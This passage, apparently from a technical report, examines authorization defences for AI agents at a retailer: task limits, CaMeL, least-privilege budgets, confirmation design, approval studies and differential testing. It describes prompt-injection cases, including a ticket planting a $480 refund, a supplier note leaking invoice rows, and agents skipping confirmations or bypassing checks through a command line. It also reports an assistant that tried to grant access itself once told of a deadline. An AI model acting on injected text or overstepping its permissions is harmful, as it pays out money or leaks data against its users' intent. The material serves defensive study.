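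Auth0 also points out that the facts stay in place if the deletion fails. An expiry time on each task would be a sensible precaution.

### CaMeL's separation of plan and data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is meant to keep untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a step involves untrusted text, such as a customer's ticket, a second model reads the text and returns a value. The second model has no tools and can't change the program.

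For Daniel's request, the plan would contain a $60 refund on order 9020 before either model had read the ticket. A hidden instruction could distort a summary of the complaint but could not add a second refund.

The separation is not enough if the plan uses a value from the ticket. If Daniel asks the agent to refund the repair cost that the customer mentions, the plan is correct but the customer controls the amount. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it, much as FIDES labels data. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their records. The retailer could refuse any refund whose amount came from a ticket, or require a person to confirm it.

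CaMeL relies on the retailer to write such a policy. Without a rule about where refund amounts may come from, CaMeL would still stop the ticket from changing the plan but might refund the wrong amount.

### Hiding tools and putting a price on authority

Another approach is to keep a dangerous tool off the agent's list until the task needs it. AgenTRIM, which Yang and colleagues cite among recent work on controls outside the model that restrict its tools, filters the tools at each step. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a related design in detail.

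In one design, each tool has a low, medium or high risk level. A riskier tool also has conditions that must hold before the agent can see it, such as "the user has confirmed the recipient". Only trusted steps, such as a confirmation from the user, can satisfy these conditions, so text from a ticket or email can't.

The system then chooses a sequence of tools by adding up the number of steps and a penalty for risk:

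> score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low-risk tools have a risk of 0, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools 4. λ (lambda) sets how much the company cares about risk, and the lowest score wins. Suppose Daniel wants to know which refunds are waiting. The agent could make three small, low-risk lookups or use one high-risk tool that emails out a full export of orders. The lookups score 3, one point per step, and the export scores 1 + 4λ. The export wins if λ is 0 because it takes fewer steps, but the lookups win if λ is above 0.5. Iyer and Babu set λ to 2 by default, which gives the export a score of 9.

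On the paper's own benchmark, this design stopped every targeted injection from triggering a high-risk call, and agents still completed tasks that required authorization. Tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. However, the protection failed when injected text could satisfy the conditions itself, for example by marking a recipient as confirmed. The design also doesn't check the details of a call, so once Daniel had confirmed a refund, the refund tool would be visible and nothing would distinguish a $60 refund from a $480 one.

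The planning calculation takes place outside the agent's model. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes showing the cost of authority to the model that plans the work. It begins with a user who asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, which requires two read-only tools. If the user signs in with a common type of broad token, the agent can use about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes.

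In this proposal, an agent starts with a small amount of authority and can borrow more for a limited time. Each loan draws on a budget that slowly refills. Reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9, so the agent has an incentive to request narrow authority and return what it no longer needs. A separate service issues the loans and enforces the budget, since an agent misled by an attacker may ignore that incentive.

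Parkinson and colleagues suggest that no session should combine untrusted text, sensitive data and the ability to change something or send data out. Their cost multiplier is 1.5 with one of these, 3 with two, and infinite with all three. An agent that has read a customer's ticket and private records therefore could not issue a refund in the same session. The retailer would have to deny that agent access to payments and have a person or a separate program send the refund.

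Elastic least privilege is a proposal, and Parkinson and colleagues leave how well it works to future research. The budget could create a new weakness, because injected text might make an agent use it up on pointless requests before finishing its real task. That would inconvenience Daniel, but it would not send anyone money.

### What the test results mean

AgentDojo is the most common test in this work. It gives an agent everyday tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work (email, calendars and files). It also plants instructions in the text that tools return, each meant to make the agent complete a task for the attacker. Researchers measure how often the attacker's task succeeds, and how often the agent finishes the user's task with and without an attack.

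Shi and colleagues also used ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios and five types of attack. The main published figures for Progent and PAuth are:

| System and test | Without the system | With the system | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% | Completion rate maintained |
| Progent on AgentDojo, first policy only | 39.9% | 2.5% | Completion rate maintained |
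| Progent on ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Completion rate maintained |
| PAuth on AuthBench | Every call that changed only the details got through | None of 634 altered calls got through without the user's approval | All 100 tasks ran without extra approval |

The Progent figures come from its May 2026 version and use GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. Shi and colleagues set Progent to accept every expansion, as a careless user might. They intended this as a worst case, but it also meant that the solver blocked nothing in the main test. The fall from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent came from the policies GPT-4o wrote and from how rarely it proposed harmful changes. The result is impressive, but an attacker might succeed more often with text designed to mislead GPT-4o when it writes the policies.

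The second row of the table is more informative for Daniel's case. The model wrote that first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent had read any hostile text, and the policy produced nearly all the improvement. Later updates reduced successful attacks by only another 1.5 percentage points.

PAuth's result comes from AuthBench, which Sharma and colleagues built from AgentDojo and an added set of shopping tasks. The benchmark's 634 altered calls contain a changed detail, use the wrong tool or skip a condition. None of them comes from an agent obeying injected text, so the result is not an attack success rate. In PAuth, "blocked" means that the service asked the user, so a user who approves everything would still let the altered calls through.

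*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. On the same benchmark, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds it much more secure than filtering the agent's tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's instructions around that text, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". Neither result supports ranking CaMeL against Progent, which has different policies and handles unexpected steps differently.

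Iyer and Babu's results come from their own benchmark, so they shouldn't be ranked with the others either. A fair comparison would use the same agent, tasks and attacks for every system, and the same person or rule to answer approval requests. It would also need attackers who know how each system works.

These systems also add different kinds of delay. Progent uses a model to write the first policy and sometimes to update it. PAuth needs one translation at each service for each task, and ordinary code then checks the calls. Users may notice the approvals most. On AgentDojo, 6 per cent of Progent's policy updates needed approval. PAuth needed none for its 100 ordinary tasks, although 44 of them involved at least three tool calls and 26 at least five.

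### When the limit comes from a sentence

The main objection to task limits is that they usually start as natural language. Daniel's request for $60 on order 9020 is unusually precise. He might instead write, "Sort out the customer with the cracked kettle." A model would then have to guess whether this allows a refund, how large it may be, and whether the agent may also send an apology or order a replacement.

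Christodorescu and colleagues argue that limiting an agent's permissions to its task is harder than writing permissions for an ordinary app. An app's developer can decide in advance what it needs, and others can inspect its code. An agent has only the user's request, which may be incomplete or change. In their example, a developer tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the developer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write. But it has now read text from strangers, so using its full memory to work out the new limit is risky. Clearing that memory would be safe but would lose useful context.

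A limit can be too narrow. If the model interprets "sort out" as reading the order and replying to the customer, the agent can't issue the refund Daniel wanted. In Auth0's example, a user asks an agent to schedule a meeting and then to send the agenda. A limit based on the first request would block the second.

A limit can also be too broad. For example, the model might allow any refund up to the panel's $500 on any of the customer's orders. This can happen because of a naming problem. Auth0 notes that people refer to things by descriptions such as "the design channel", while a permission system needs an exact identifier. If the application can't find the identifier, it should ask the user rather than grant access to every channel.

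Borrowed code can also give an agent more authority than its task needs. *Skills* are packages of instructions and programs that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. *SkillScope* (2026) describes a tool that looks for actions in a skill that go beyond the user's task. The tool found such actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or about 10 per cent. Restricting those skills reduced the number of excess actions that ran by 88.56 per cent without preventing legitimate tasks from finishing. The excess actions that still ran show that automatically comparing code with the task can miss some excess permissions.

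Finally, an attacker may manipulate the limit. If the model reads the customer's ticket before writing Daniel's policy, someone can hide a line in the ticket telling it to include a $480 refund in the task. The refund service would then enforce the attacker's limit. Enforcement stops the agent from exceeding the limit, but it can't detect that the limit includes something Daniel never wanted. Auth0's argument that enforcement makes the system work even when the inference is wrong is therefore too optimistic.

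In the worst case, a manipulated task limit gives the agent every permission that Daniel and the panel both have. The agent can then refund up to $500 on any order, just as it could without a task limit. The objection shows that task limits don't reliably capture what somebody wants, but it isn't a reason to leave them out. There are three main ways to make them more reliable.

#### Writing the limits in advance

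A company can have people write the limits for common tasks. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers wrote and reviewed the permitted actions and resources for each test task. The model could not create or extend these permissions, and the service checked each call's action and resources against them before running it. This approach does not rely on a model to guess what a request means, and the paper does not claim that its system understands intent.

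For the refund panel, an administrator could write a template for "one refund on one order", with blanks for the order and the amount. Daniel would fill in the blanks in a form that the agent can't change. His entries would become the task limit, so no model would have to interpret his wording. Sharma and colleagues mention a similar, older idea, in which dragging a file onto an upload button gives permission to upload only that file.

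Templates work well for jobs that people do every day, but are much less useful for a job like "deal with this week's complaints", where the agent doesn't know in advance how many refunds will be involved. Zhang and colleagues argue that policies people write and maintain by hand quickly become inadequate as an agent's plans change. *Extending the Formalism* adds that writing them is error-prone, even with tools that check for mistakes. The retailer could still use fixed rules for the most serious actions, such as sending money or deleting records, and let a model propose limits for the rest.

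#### Setting the limit before reading anything untrusted

The model can also write the limit while it has only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. Progent's first policy, PAuth's translations and CaMeL's plan all work this way. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents with CapScope, a system that predicts what authority a task will need and sets that as the maximum before the agent can read any files or tool results. If the agent later gives part of the work to a helper, the helper's authority must stay within that maximum.

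This is the best protection against a hidden instruction in the ticket, because the limit is set before the agent opens the ticket. It relies on Daniel's request being trustworthy. If he pastes the customer's complaint into the chat, any hidden instruction in it becomes part of the request. The tool descriptions must also come from a source the retailer trusts, since the model reads them too.

Alice's to-do list also creates a practical problem because it contains the task, but the agent doesn't read it until after the first policy is set. The agent will fail at work like this unless it can widen its limit later, and then it has to distinguish Alice's real instruction from one that an attacker added, when both arrive in an email.

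Separate agents can reduce the damage when this distinction fails. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping a user's long-term information in one agent and creating a temporary agent for each task. The temporary agent receives only the information its task needs, and the system discards the agent afterwards, so an instruction that misleads it can't carry over to the next task. At the retailer, an agent handling the kettle complaint could receive one order and one ticket, so it would have no other customer's details to reveal.

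#### Asking the user

When the agent needs more than its limit allows, the system can ask Daniel. Progent can ask before it expands a policy, and PAuth can ask about a particular refund. Auth0 suggests sending a request to the user's phone when nobody is at the screen. Asking "Refund $61 on order 9020?" gives Daniel much more information to judge than asking whether the agent may issue refunds.

People often approve what software asks them to approve. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company's report that users of its coding agent accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. This suggests that a system can't count on users to refuse every prompt an attacker causes, though it doesn't show that users were careless, since most of the prompts may have been reasonable. Confirmation screens have the same problem even when the limits behind them are correct.

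A good first limit should help by reducing the number of questions Daniel sees. If the agent already has permission to send the $60 refund, it doesn't need to ask him. A request for $480 on order 9177 would then be the only question he sees, and he would be more likely to notice that it has nothing to do with a kettle.

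## What harm can a correctly bound interface still do?

Suppose the retailer has built everything correctly, so the refund service identifies each viewer from a verified token, checks current permissions as it saves each refund, and applies the panel's $500 limit. Daniel opens a panel that the agent composed that morning and clicks "View" beside order 9177, expecting to read the order. The button instead sends a $480 refund. The service pays it because Daniel may issue that refund, the panel's limit covers it, and the request came from his own session.

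A task limit could have stopped the payment, but Daniel was only looking through the morning's orders and nobody had set one. His authority was used for a payment he didn't intend. Malicious code can misuse a powerful viewer's rights in the same way, but this can also happen when nobody is malicious.

### Buttons with the wrong label

In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) study buttons whose labels don't match their actions. When an agent describes a screen as data, a button's label and its action are separate fields. A format check confirms that both fields are present and have the right type, so a button labelled "View invoice" passes even if its action deletes an account.

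Uddin and Hajira generated 4,000 screen descriptions and altered 1,000 of them with one of five attacks, including swapped labels. They then trained three detectors on 18 numerical features of each screen. The best one caught 148 of the 200 malicious screens in the test set and raised 3 false alarms on 600 harmless ones. Its misses were mostly swapped labels and some data leaks. One reason is that the features describe the whole screen. The feature designed to catch mismatched buttons divides their number by the number of components, so one bad button among 20 components scores 0.05.

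When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If one screen in 1,000 were malicious, a company that checked 100,000 screens at these rates would get 74 real alarms and about 500 false ones. The test screens were also synthetic, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. A company could use the detector to choose screens for a person to inspect, but shouldn't rely on it to protect payments.

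Wrong controls also appear without an attacker. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) examined interfaces that models generated for exploring business questions. Depending on the model, 35.5 to 81.9 per cent of the interfaces that displayed successfully had at least one component that didn't match what the user wanted. One interface generated by GPT-5 wrongly reported that a $950,000 target was unachievable. The error was in the generated code, and nothing on the screen showed it.

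Revising an interface can break a control that used to work. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 150 tasks, each with an initial request and four revisions. A third of the tasks involved data held by outside tools, as the refund panel does. The best model on those tasks, GPT-5.5, produced an acceptable interface in 62.8 per cent of turns, but in all five turns of only 20 per cent of tasks. Across the eight models, a version of these interfaces that passed was followed by another that passed 52.4 per cent of the time. These figures don't measure how often buttons become dangerous, since a failure could be a confusing layout or a missing feature, and newer models may do better. But Lena can't assume that a button she has tested still works the same way after the agent adds a filter.

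Models can also reproduce the manipulative designs common on shopping sites. *Deception at Scale* (2025) found that generated deal banners, account creation forms, and screens for joining or cancelling a membership were the most likely to contain these designs, while search panels and order tracking rarely did.

The retailer can prevent the "View" button by not letting the agent write labels for actions that matter. In a format such as A2UI, developers could supply a refund button that takes an order and an amount and sets its label automatically, for example to "Refund $480". The agent could place the button but not rename it. If the agent writes the page's HTML, it can draw any button. In that case, the retailer could give the panel a read-only token and send every refund through a separate page that its own developers wrote.

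### Clickjacking and request forgery

Two older attacks on websites also use a person's authority without their intent. In *clickjacking*, an attacker's page loads the real refund page in a transparent frame and places it over a harmless button, such as "Play video". When Priya tries to play the video, she clicks the refund button instead. Cross-site request forgery, described earlier, doesn't require her to click on the real page, because the attacker's site can make her browser send the request with her session cookie. In both cases, the service receives a request from the right person for something she is allowed to do.

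The usual defences separate a company's own pages from everyone else's. A site can tell browsers not to display its pages inside another site's frame, and it can require a secret value that only its own pages have. These defences work well against both attacks, but they don't help with Daniel's "View" button because it is on the retailer's own page, so its request carries the correct secret value and follows a genuine click.

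Some people also let an agent operate a browser for them, and the agent may be easier to trick than they are. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a harmless-looking button covered a hidden element from another site. One click by the agent submitted a payment in a signed-in session. The agent chose where to click from a screenshot and didn't check that the button would do what its label suggested. In another experiment, agents clicked on hostile pop-ups 86 per cent of the time on average, and telling them to ignore pop-ups didn't help. These results are for agents, so they don't show how often a misleading button would fool Priya, but they suggest that she shouldn't rely on a browser agent to notice one.

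### When each step is allowed

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which every control does what its label suggests. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user may read the invoices, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the agent may use the email tool. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

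Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing permissions one at a time will miss such cases. Parisel proposes drawing a graph of which agents can influence which others. An arrow joins two agents if the first can write something the second reads, or if they can exchange messages, provided that their combined permissions span enough of the company to matter. An agent's reach then includes the actions of every agent found by following the arrows from it.

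At the retailer, an agent that summarises tickets may have no access to payments. But if the refund agent reads those summaries, an instruction hidden in a ticket can reach it. Parisel's theory has not been tested by experiment, and an arrow shows only that influence is possible. The theory is probably most useful for helping a company decide which agents to keep apart.

A system has to keep a record of the earlier steps to stop a bad combination as it happens. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that attaches to each new file the history of everything that went into it, much as FIDES combines labels. Before an action runs, the monitor compares this history with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

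In a test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, including 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. Without memory of those steps, it detected only 16 of the 80. Blocking both violations and unknowns cut attack runs with unauthorized effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for an agent using Llama-3.1-8B, and from 58 to 7 for one using Qwen3-8B. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The reduction in unauthorized effects is large, although the models are small and the test cases were scripted.

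The monitor did much worse with incomplete records, finding 51 of the 80 multi-step violations. This is a serious limitation for a company whose agent reads in one supplier's system and posts in another's, because neither system has the full history.

### Forty refunds of $95

The simplest harmful combination is the same action many times. Suppose a script in Priya's panel sends forty refunds of $95, each on a different order in her region. Every order cost more than $95 and has had no earlier refund. All forty requests pass the five tests in the refund service, and the retailer loses $3,800. The company could add several kinds of limit:

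| Limit | Refunds that go through | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per refund (the existing rule) | 40 | $3,800 |
| $100 per order | 40 | $3,800 |
| 10 refunds per hour | 10 in the first hour, all 40 within four hours | $950, rising to $3,800 |
| $500 per viewer per day | 5 | $475 |
| $200 per receiving account per month | 2 if one account receives them all, 40 if each goes to a different account | $190 or $3,800 |
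| A second person's approval above $300 per day | 3, until somebody approves more | $285 |

A rate limit gives somebody time to notice, but doesn't cap the loss if nobody is watching. A limit on the daily total caps each day's loss, but an attacker who took $475 on each of 20 working days would still get $9,500. So the retailer also needs a limit on the total over a longer period.

The binding guarantee can enforce these limits only if the payment system's rules include them. If the rules cap the daily total, Priya has no permission for the sixth refund, and a bound panel must refuse it. If they cap only single refunds, she is permitted to make all forty. Many companies may have managed without a daily cap because people enter refunds slowly. Entering forty by hand could take much of an afternoon, while a script can send them in seconds.

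The service should count Priya's refunds across every panel and screen she uses. Otherwise, she could reset the total by opening another panel. It should also count the panel's refunds across all its viewers. If ten support workers each opened the faulty panel, it could send four refunds from each session. Each person would have refunded $380, but the total would again be $3,800. A daily limit of $2,000 for the panel would stop it after 21 refunds.

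*Separation of duties* means that no one person can complete a sensitive job alone. Priya could request refunds beyond $300 a day, but only Daniel could approve them. This suits the retailer better than a fixed ceiling, because a recalled kettle might give Priya forty legitimate refunds in one morning. But it works only if Daniel can judge the requests independently. If the agent that proposed the refunds also writes the summary he reads, one hidden instruction can mislead both the agent and Daniel. The approver shouldn't be an agent. Parisel warns that an agent with no access of its own can still do harm if it can approve other people's access.

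Surapani and colleagues' review identifies limits on combined actions and enforcement while an agent is running as the main unresolved gaps. Ordinary programming can limit combined refunds in one database, since the service can add up earlier refunds in the same transaction that issues a new one. It is much harder to limit combined actions across several companies' systems, or to decide how many customer records an agent may read in a day when each lookup is reasonable.

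### What a sound confirmation needs

The retailer could also ask Daniel to confirm each refund. The consent prompt in an MCP Apps host is similar, but an "Approve" button alone isn't enough to make a confirmation useful.

*A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update by product manager Vivek Vuppala, gives a hypothetical example. Emily asks her company's assistant for permission to view a customer's usage dashboard. The assistant finds the dashboard, a policy check confirms that she may request access, and the assistant shows her what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.

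That permission expires if the assistant doesn't use it. The request system compares the submission with the record and accepts a match only once. A retry returns the original tracking number. A different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation. For riskier requests, Vuppala recommends a step that the agent can't perform, such as a passkey or a biometric check.

Emily then mentions that the dashboard's owner is away and asks the assistant to grant the access itself. The assistant tries, but the application refuses because the assistant has no permission to do so. Vuppala based this on a real test in which an assistant was told about an absent owner and a deadline, and tried to change the permissions directly.

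The design's one weak point is that the assistant displays the request to Emily, so a misled assistant could show her one dashboard and submit another. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by taking the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record of the pending action, never from the agent's description. They also require another check if any of those details change after the review.

For Daniel's refund, the two designs could combine as follows:

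1. The panel proposes a $480 refund on order 9177. The refund service saves this as a pending request and doesn't pay.
2. The service opens its own page, outside the panel, and writes the text from the saved request: "Refund $480.00 on order 9177 to the card ending 4417". Daniel can now see that the "View" button was wrong.
3. If he does want the refund, he approves it with a passkey, a cryptographic key that his phone or laptop uses only after he unlocks it. The approval includes a hash of the saved request, so it doesn't work for any other order or amount.
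4. The service checks his permissions again, saves the refund and marks the approval as used, all in one transaction. If he does nothing for two minutes, the request expires.

Other sites must not be able to display this page in a frame, or an attacker could try clickjacking on the confirmation itself.

### How often people approve the wrong thing

Even a well-designed confirmation depends on the person who reads it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which exceeded the user's request. People who had to approve every action approved about 40 per cent of the excessive ones.

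Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt helps. They divided 80 volunteers among four designs and gave each person 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
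| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information made a large difference, but the evidence for the single statement is weaker. After adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the malicious requests.

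Both studies counted wrong approvals, which can come from misunderstanding a prompt as well as from not reading it. They also included far more bad requests than most people would see at work. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when bad requests are rare, so a real support team may have a higher error rate than these studies found.

Reports from people who use agents suggest that habit is already a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.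 According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in released products show only a raw command on a single line.

A record of many approvals is also poor evidence that somebody trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may keep approving out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to get on with their work.

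### Saving prompts for serious actions

The usual reply is that a system should ask less often, and only about actions with serious consequences. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that asks for approval of high-stakes actions and keeps the agent's questions and requests for help to a minimum.

Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't a solution in itself. Another group in that study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting something. Their average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but about 60 per cent of the excessive actions went ahead, 20 percentage points more than with a prompt for every action. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. The study shows that removing some prompts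 may not make people judge the remaining ones better, but it doesn't prove that asking less makes people careless, because the groups differed in more than the number of prompts.

The reply is still right for the refund panel, as long as the server's limits cover whatever the prompts don't. Priya should have to confirm a payment to a new account or a refund that takes her past $300 for the day, but not a search or a $9 refund to the customer's original card.

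The company should write these triggers as fixed rules rather than let the agent judge which actions are risky. Shahriar and colleagues describe agents that skipped a confirmation when someone presented the request as an accessibility need. Splitting a sensitive action into smaller steps also kept the confirmation from appearing. A rule based on the day's total would catch this kind of splitting.

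The interface should also request one confirmation for all forty refunds. At 33 seconds each, separate confirmations would take Priya 22 minutes, and by the end she would probably be clicking without reading. A single page could show the $3,800 total, the number of accounts receiving money, and any order that differs from the rest.

For small refunds, being able to undo a mistake may be more useful than a prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can reverse an action. The retailer could go further by holding each small refund for ten minutes before paying it and listing the held refunds so Priya can cancel any she didn't intend. That would have saved most of the $3,800 if she had looked at the list in time. It would not help once the card processor has paid a refund to a stranger's account, so the retailer should ask for confirmation before making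 such a payment.

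## How can the guarantee be tested?

The agent may rewrite the refund panel whenever Lena asks for a change, so nobody can click through every screen it might compose. But those screens can only use the finite list of operations that the retailer's servers accept, such as issuing a refund, reading an order or searching for a customer. A tester can cover the whole list, and the results stay valid however often the agent redraws the page.

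This works only while the agent can't add operations to the server. If the agent writes a whole application, including the endpoints, each new version may contain operations that nobody has tested. The company then has to list and test them before anyone uses that version.

### The same request from different people

The guarantee leads to a simple test: a request must never succeed through the interface if the same user's direct request fails. For each operation, a tester would:

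1. Put a test copy of the payment system into a known state.
2. Send a request directly to the payment system as one user, and record whether it took effect.
3. Restore the original state.
4. Send the same request as the same user through the panel's server.
5. Report a failure if only the panel's request took effect.

This is a *differential test*, which compares how two systems handle the same input. Without step 3, the first refund might use up the order's remaining value, and the second would then fail for a reason unrelated to permissions. The tester should copy and edit the panel's requests instead of clicking its buttons, because a hidden button would conceal a missing permission check.

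Order 8841 is again the $250 order in West. Suppose order 8842 is a $2,400 order in East, and Omar works in the warehouse and has no refund permission.

| Request | Sent directly | Sent through the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Priya, $60 on order 8841 | Succeeds | May succeed |
| Priya, $60, with the order number altered to 8842 | Fails | Must fail |
| Priya, $60 on order 8841, after losing her refund permission | Fails | Must fail |
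| Daniel, $450 on order 8842 | Succeeds | May succeed |
| Daniel, $2,000 on order 8842 | Succeeds | Should fail because of the panel's $500 limit |
| Omar, $60 on order 8841 | Fails | Must fail |

In the revoked-permission test, Priya's test account must open the panel, lose the permission, and then send the request from the same session. If the tester signs in again first, the new token may hide the fault. Surapani and colleagues suggest a similar test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but cancels the permission after 45 minutes. Queries before the cancellation must succeed, and one at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent has saved its credentials. The tester should also try cancelling while a query is running.

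If the refund service itself never checks the region, Priya's altered request succeeds both ways and the comparison doesn't reveal the missing check. The tester therefore also needs a list of expected answers, taken from the company's written rules rather than the code. The tester should also check the database for the refund, because a server can save a refund and still return an error.

### Automating the test

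*AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool that automates part of this work. The tool reads an API's published description and finds pairs of endpoints, one that lists objects and one that fetches a single object. It signs in as each test user and records which objects that user's list contains. Then it requests each user's objects while signed in as someone else. It reports a leak if the reply has a success code and contains an object with the requested identifier. It checks the identifier because some servers send a success code with a general error message.

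Barach tried the tool on a small recruitment service built without an ownership check. With two users and three job applications each, the tool found all six forbidden reads, and it reported nothing on a corrected version. A scan with 50 applications per user took 114 milliseconds on one machine, so a company could run it after every code change. Barach wrote both versions of the service, so the results show that the method works but not how many flaws it would find elsewhere.

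AuthProbe also assumes that users may read whatever their own lists contain. If Priya's list wrongly included East orders, the tool would treat them as hers. It can't test objects that no list reveals unless the tester supplies their identifiers, and it doesn't model roles. It tests only reading, so it wouldn't test whether a user could issue a refund.

Kaur (2026), in *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild*, classified 84 confirmed flaws from HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security problems to companies. In 46.4 per cent of them, the attacker could change, delete or trigger something belonging to another user. A test suite that only reads data would miss those actions.

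Kaur's cases also suggest which identifiers to alter. Of the 51 flaws with a known identifier format, 39 per cent involved something other than a plain sequential number. Some identifiers looked random but were encoded numbers, which attackers decoded, increased by one and encoded again. Five flaws depended on an object's state. In a Shopify case, staff could still read a customer's personal information after a removal that should have ended their access.

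These percentages are a good reason to test writes, altered identifiers and revoked access separately, but they don't describe payment systems well. Kaur started from 200 highly upvoted public reports, and only one of the 84 confirmed flaws came from financial services.

### Looking for unchecked routes

A thorough test of the refund endpoint can't reveal a script that writes refunds straight into the database. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example. An agent may grant people read access to a code repository, and the graphical dialog checks the agent's permission. But a command-line tool reaches the same storage through code that nobody registered, so the agent can use it to get around the check.

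To find such routes, the retailer can work backwards from the effect. It would list every account that can write to the refunds table and every program that holds the card processor's merchant key. Then it would list everything that can start those programs, including web endpoints, command-line tools, scheduled jobs and MCP tools.

Two tests can reveal ways of issuing refunds that bypass the permission check. In a test environment, the retailer can set the decision point to refuse everything and then try each known way of issuing a refund. Any refund that still goes through has bypassed the check. In the live system, the retailer can compare the card processor's statement with the refund service's log. A refund with no matching "allowed" entry suggests that someone has already used an unchecked route.

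Zhu and Wang also recommend both scanning the source code and checking records of completed actions. A scan can miss routes that software adds while it is running, and the records can't rule out another way around the check.

### The graph-cut condition

Zhu and Wang put the list of routes into a form that a program can verify. Their test inventory covers 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document, sending a message or recording a payment in a ledger. An agent can cause each one through a graphical interface, a command line, an API, a script or an MCP tool, which makes 60 routes. For each route, the inventory records where a request enters, which component checks it and where its effect becomes permanent.

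The inventory forms a graph, with components as points and possible requests as arrows between them. Let π be any path along a route from its entry to its permanent effect. The *graph-cut condition* is:

> V(π) ∩ Cut ≠ ∅

Here V(π) is the set of components on the path, Cut is the set of components that enforce permissions, and ∅ is the empty set. In words, every path must pass through at least one check. A program can verify this by deleting the checks from the graph and looking for an entry that still reaches its effect. For the retailer, the graph might be:

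```
refund panel  -> refund service -> CHECK -> refunds table
support tool  -> refund service -> CHECK -> refunds table
night script  ---------------------------> refunds table
```

If CHECK is deleted, the panel and the support tool can no longer reach the table, but the night script still can. The condition fails until the retailer routes the script's requests through CHECK or removes its access.

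Two routes can pass through the same check and still behave differently, for example when a command fills in a field that a form leaves blank. Zhu and Wang therefore translate every request into a common description of its effect and apply one policy to that description. The resulting approval works only on the route that requested it. If an agent gets approval through the graphical interface and presents it on the command line, the system cancels the approval and the agent has to ask again.

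They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of their software, and every outcome matched the expected one. They also damaged the inventory in 24 ways, for example by removing routes or adding paths around the check, and their validator rejected all 24. In a comparison of partial designs, a check on the graphical interface alone gave the right answer in 576 scenarios, and one policy shared by all five interfaces did so in 1,440. The 292 scenarios the shared policy got wrong involved switching routes, a change between approval and action, or a harmful combination of permitted steps.

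These results show that the software follows its design. Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, so the figures don't measure how well the method protects against real attackers. They did not run the method inside a working product, and others can't repeat the evaluation because the code and records are private.

Zhu and Wang's proofs rest on nine assumptions. Among other things, the system must translate each request correctly, obtain current permissions from a trustworthy source, and perform the final check and the action as one indivisible step. The most demanding assumption is that the inventory matches the deployed system exactly. The graph-cut condition can expose the night script only if somebody has listed it. It also can't cover free-form shell access, because a shell command might do almost anything. Zhu and Wang advise replacing such access with a fixed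 set of operations or leaving it outside the guarantee.

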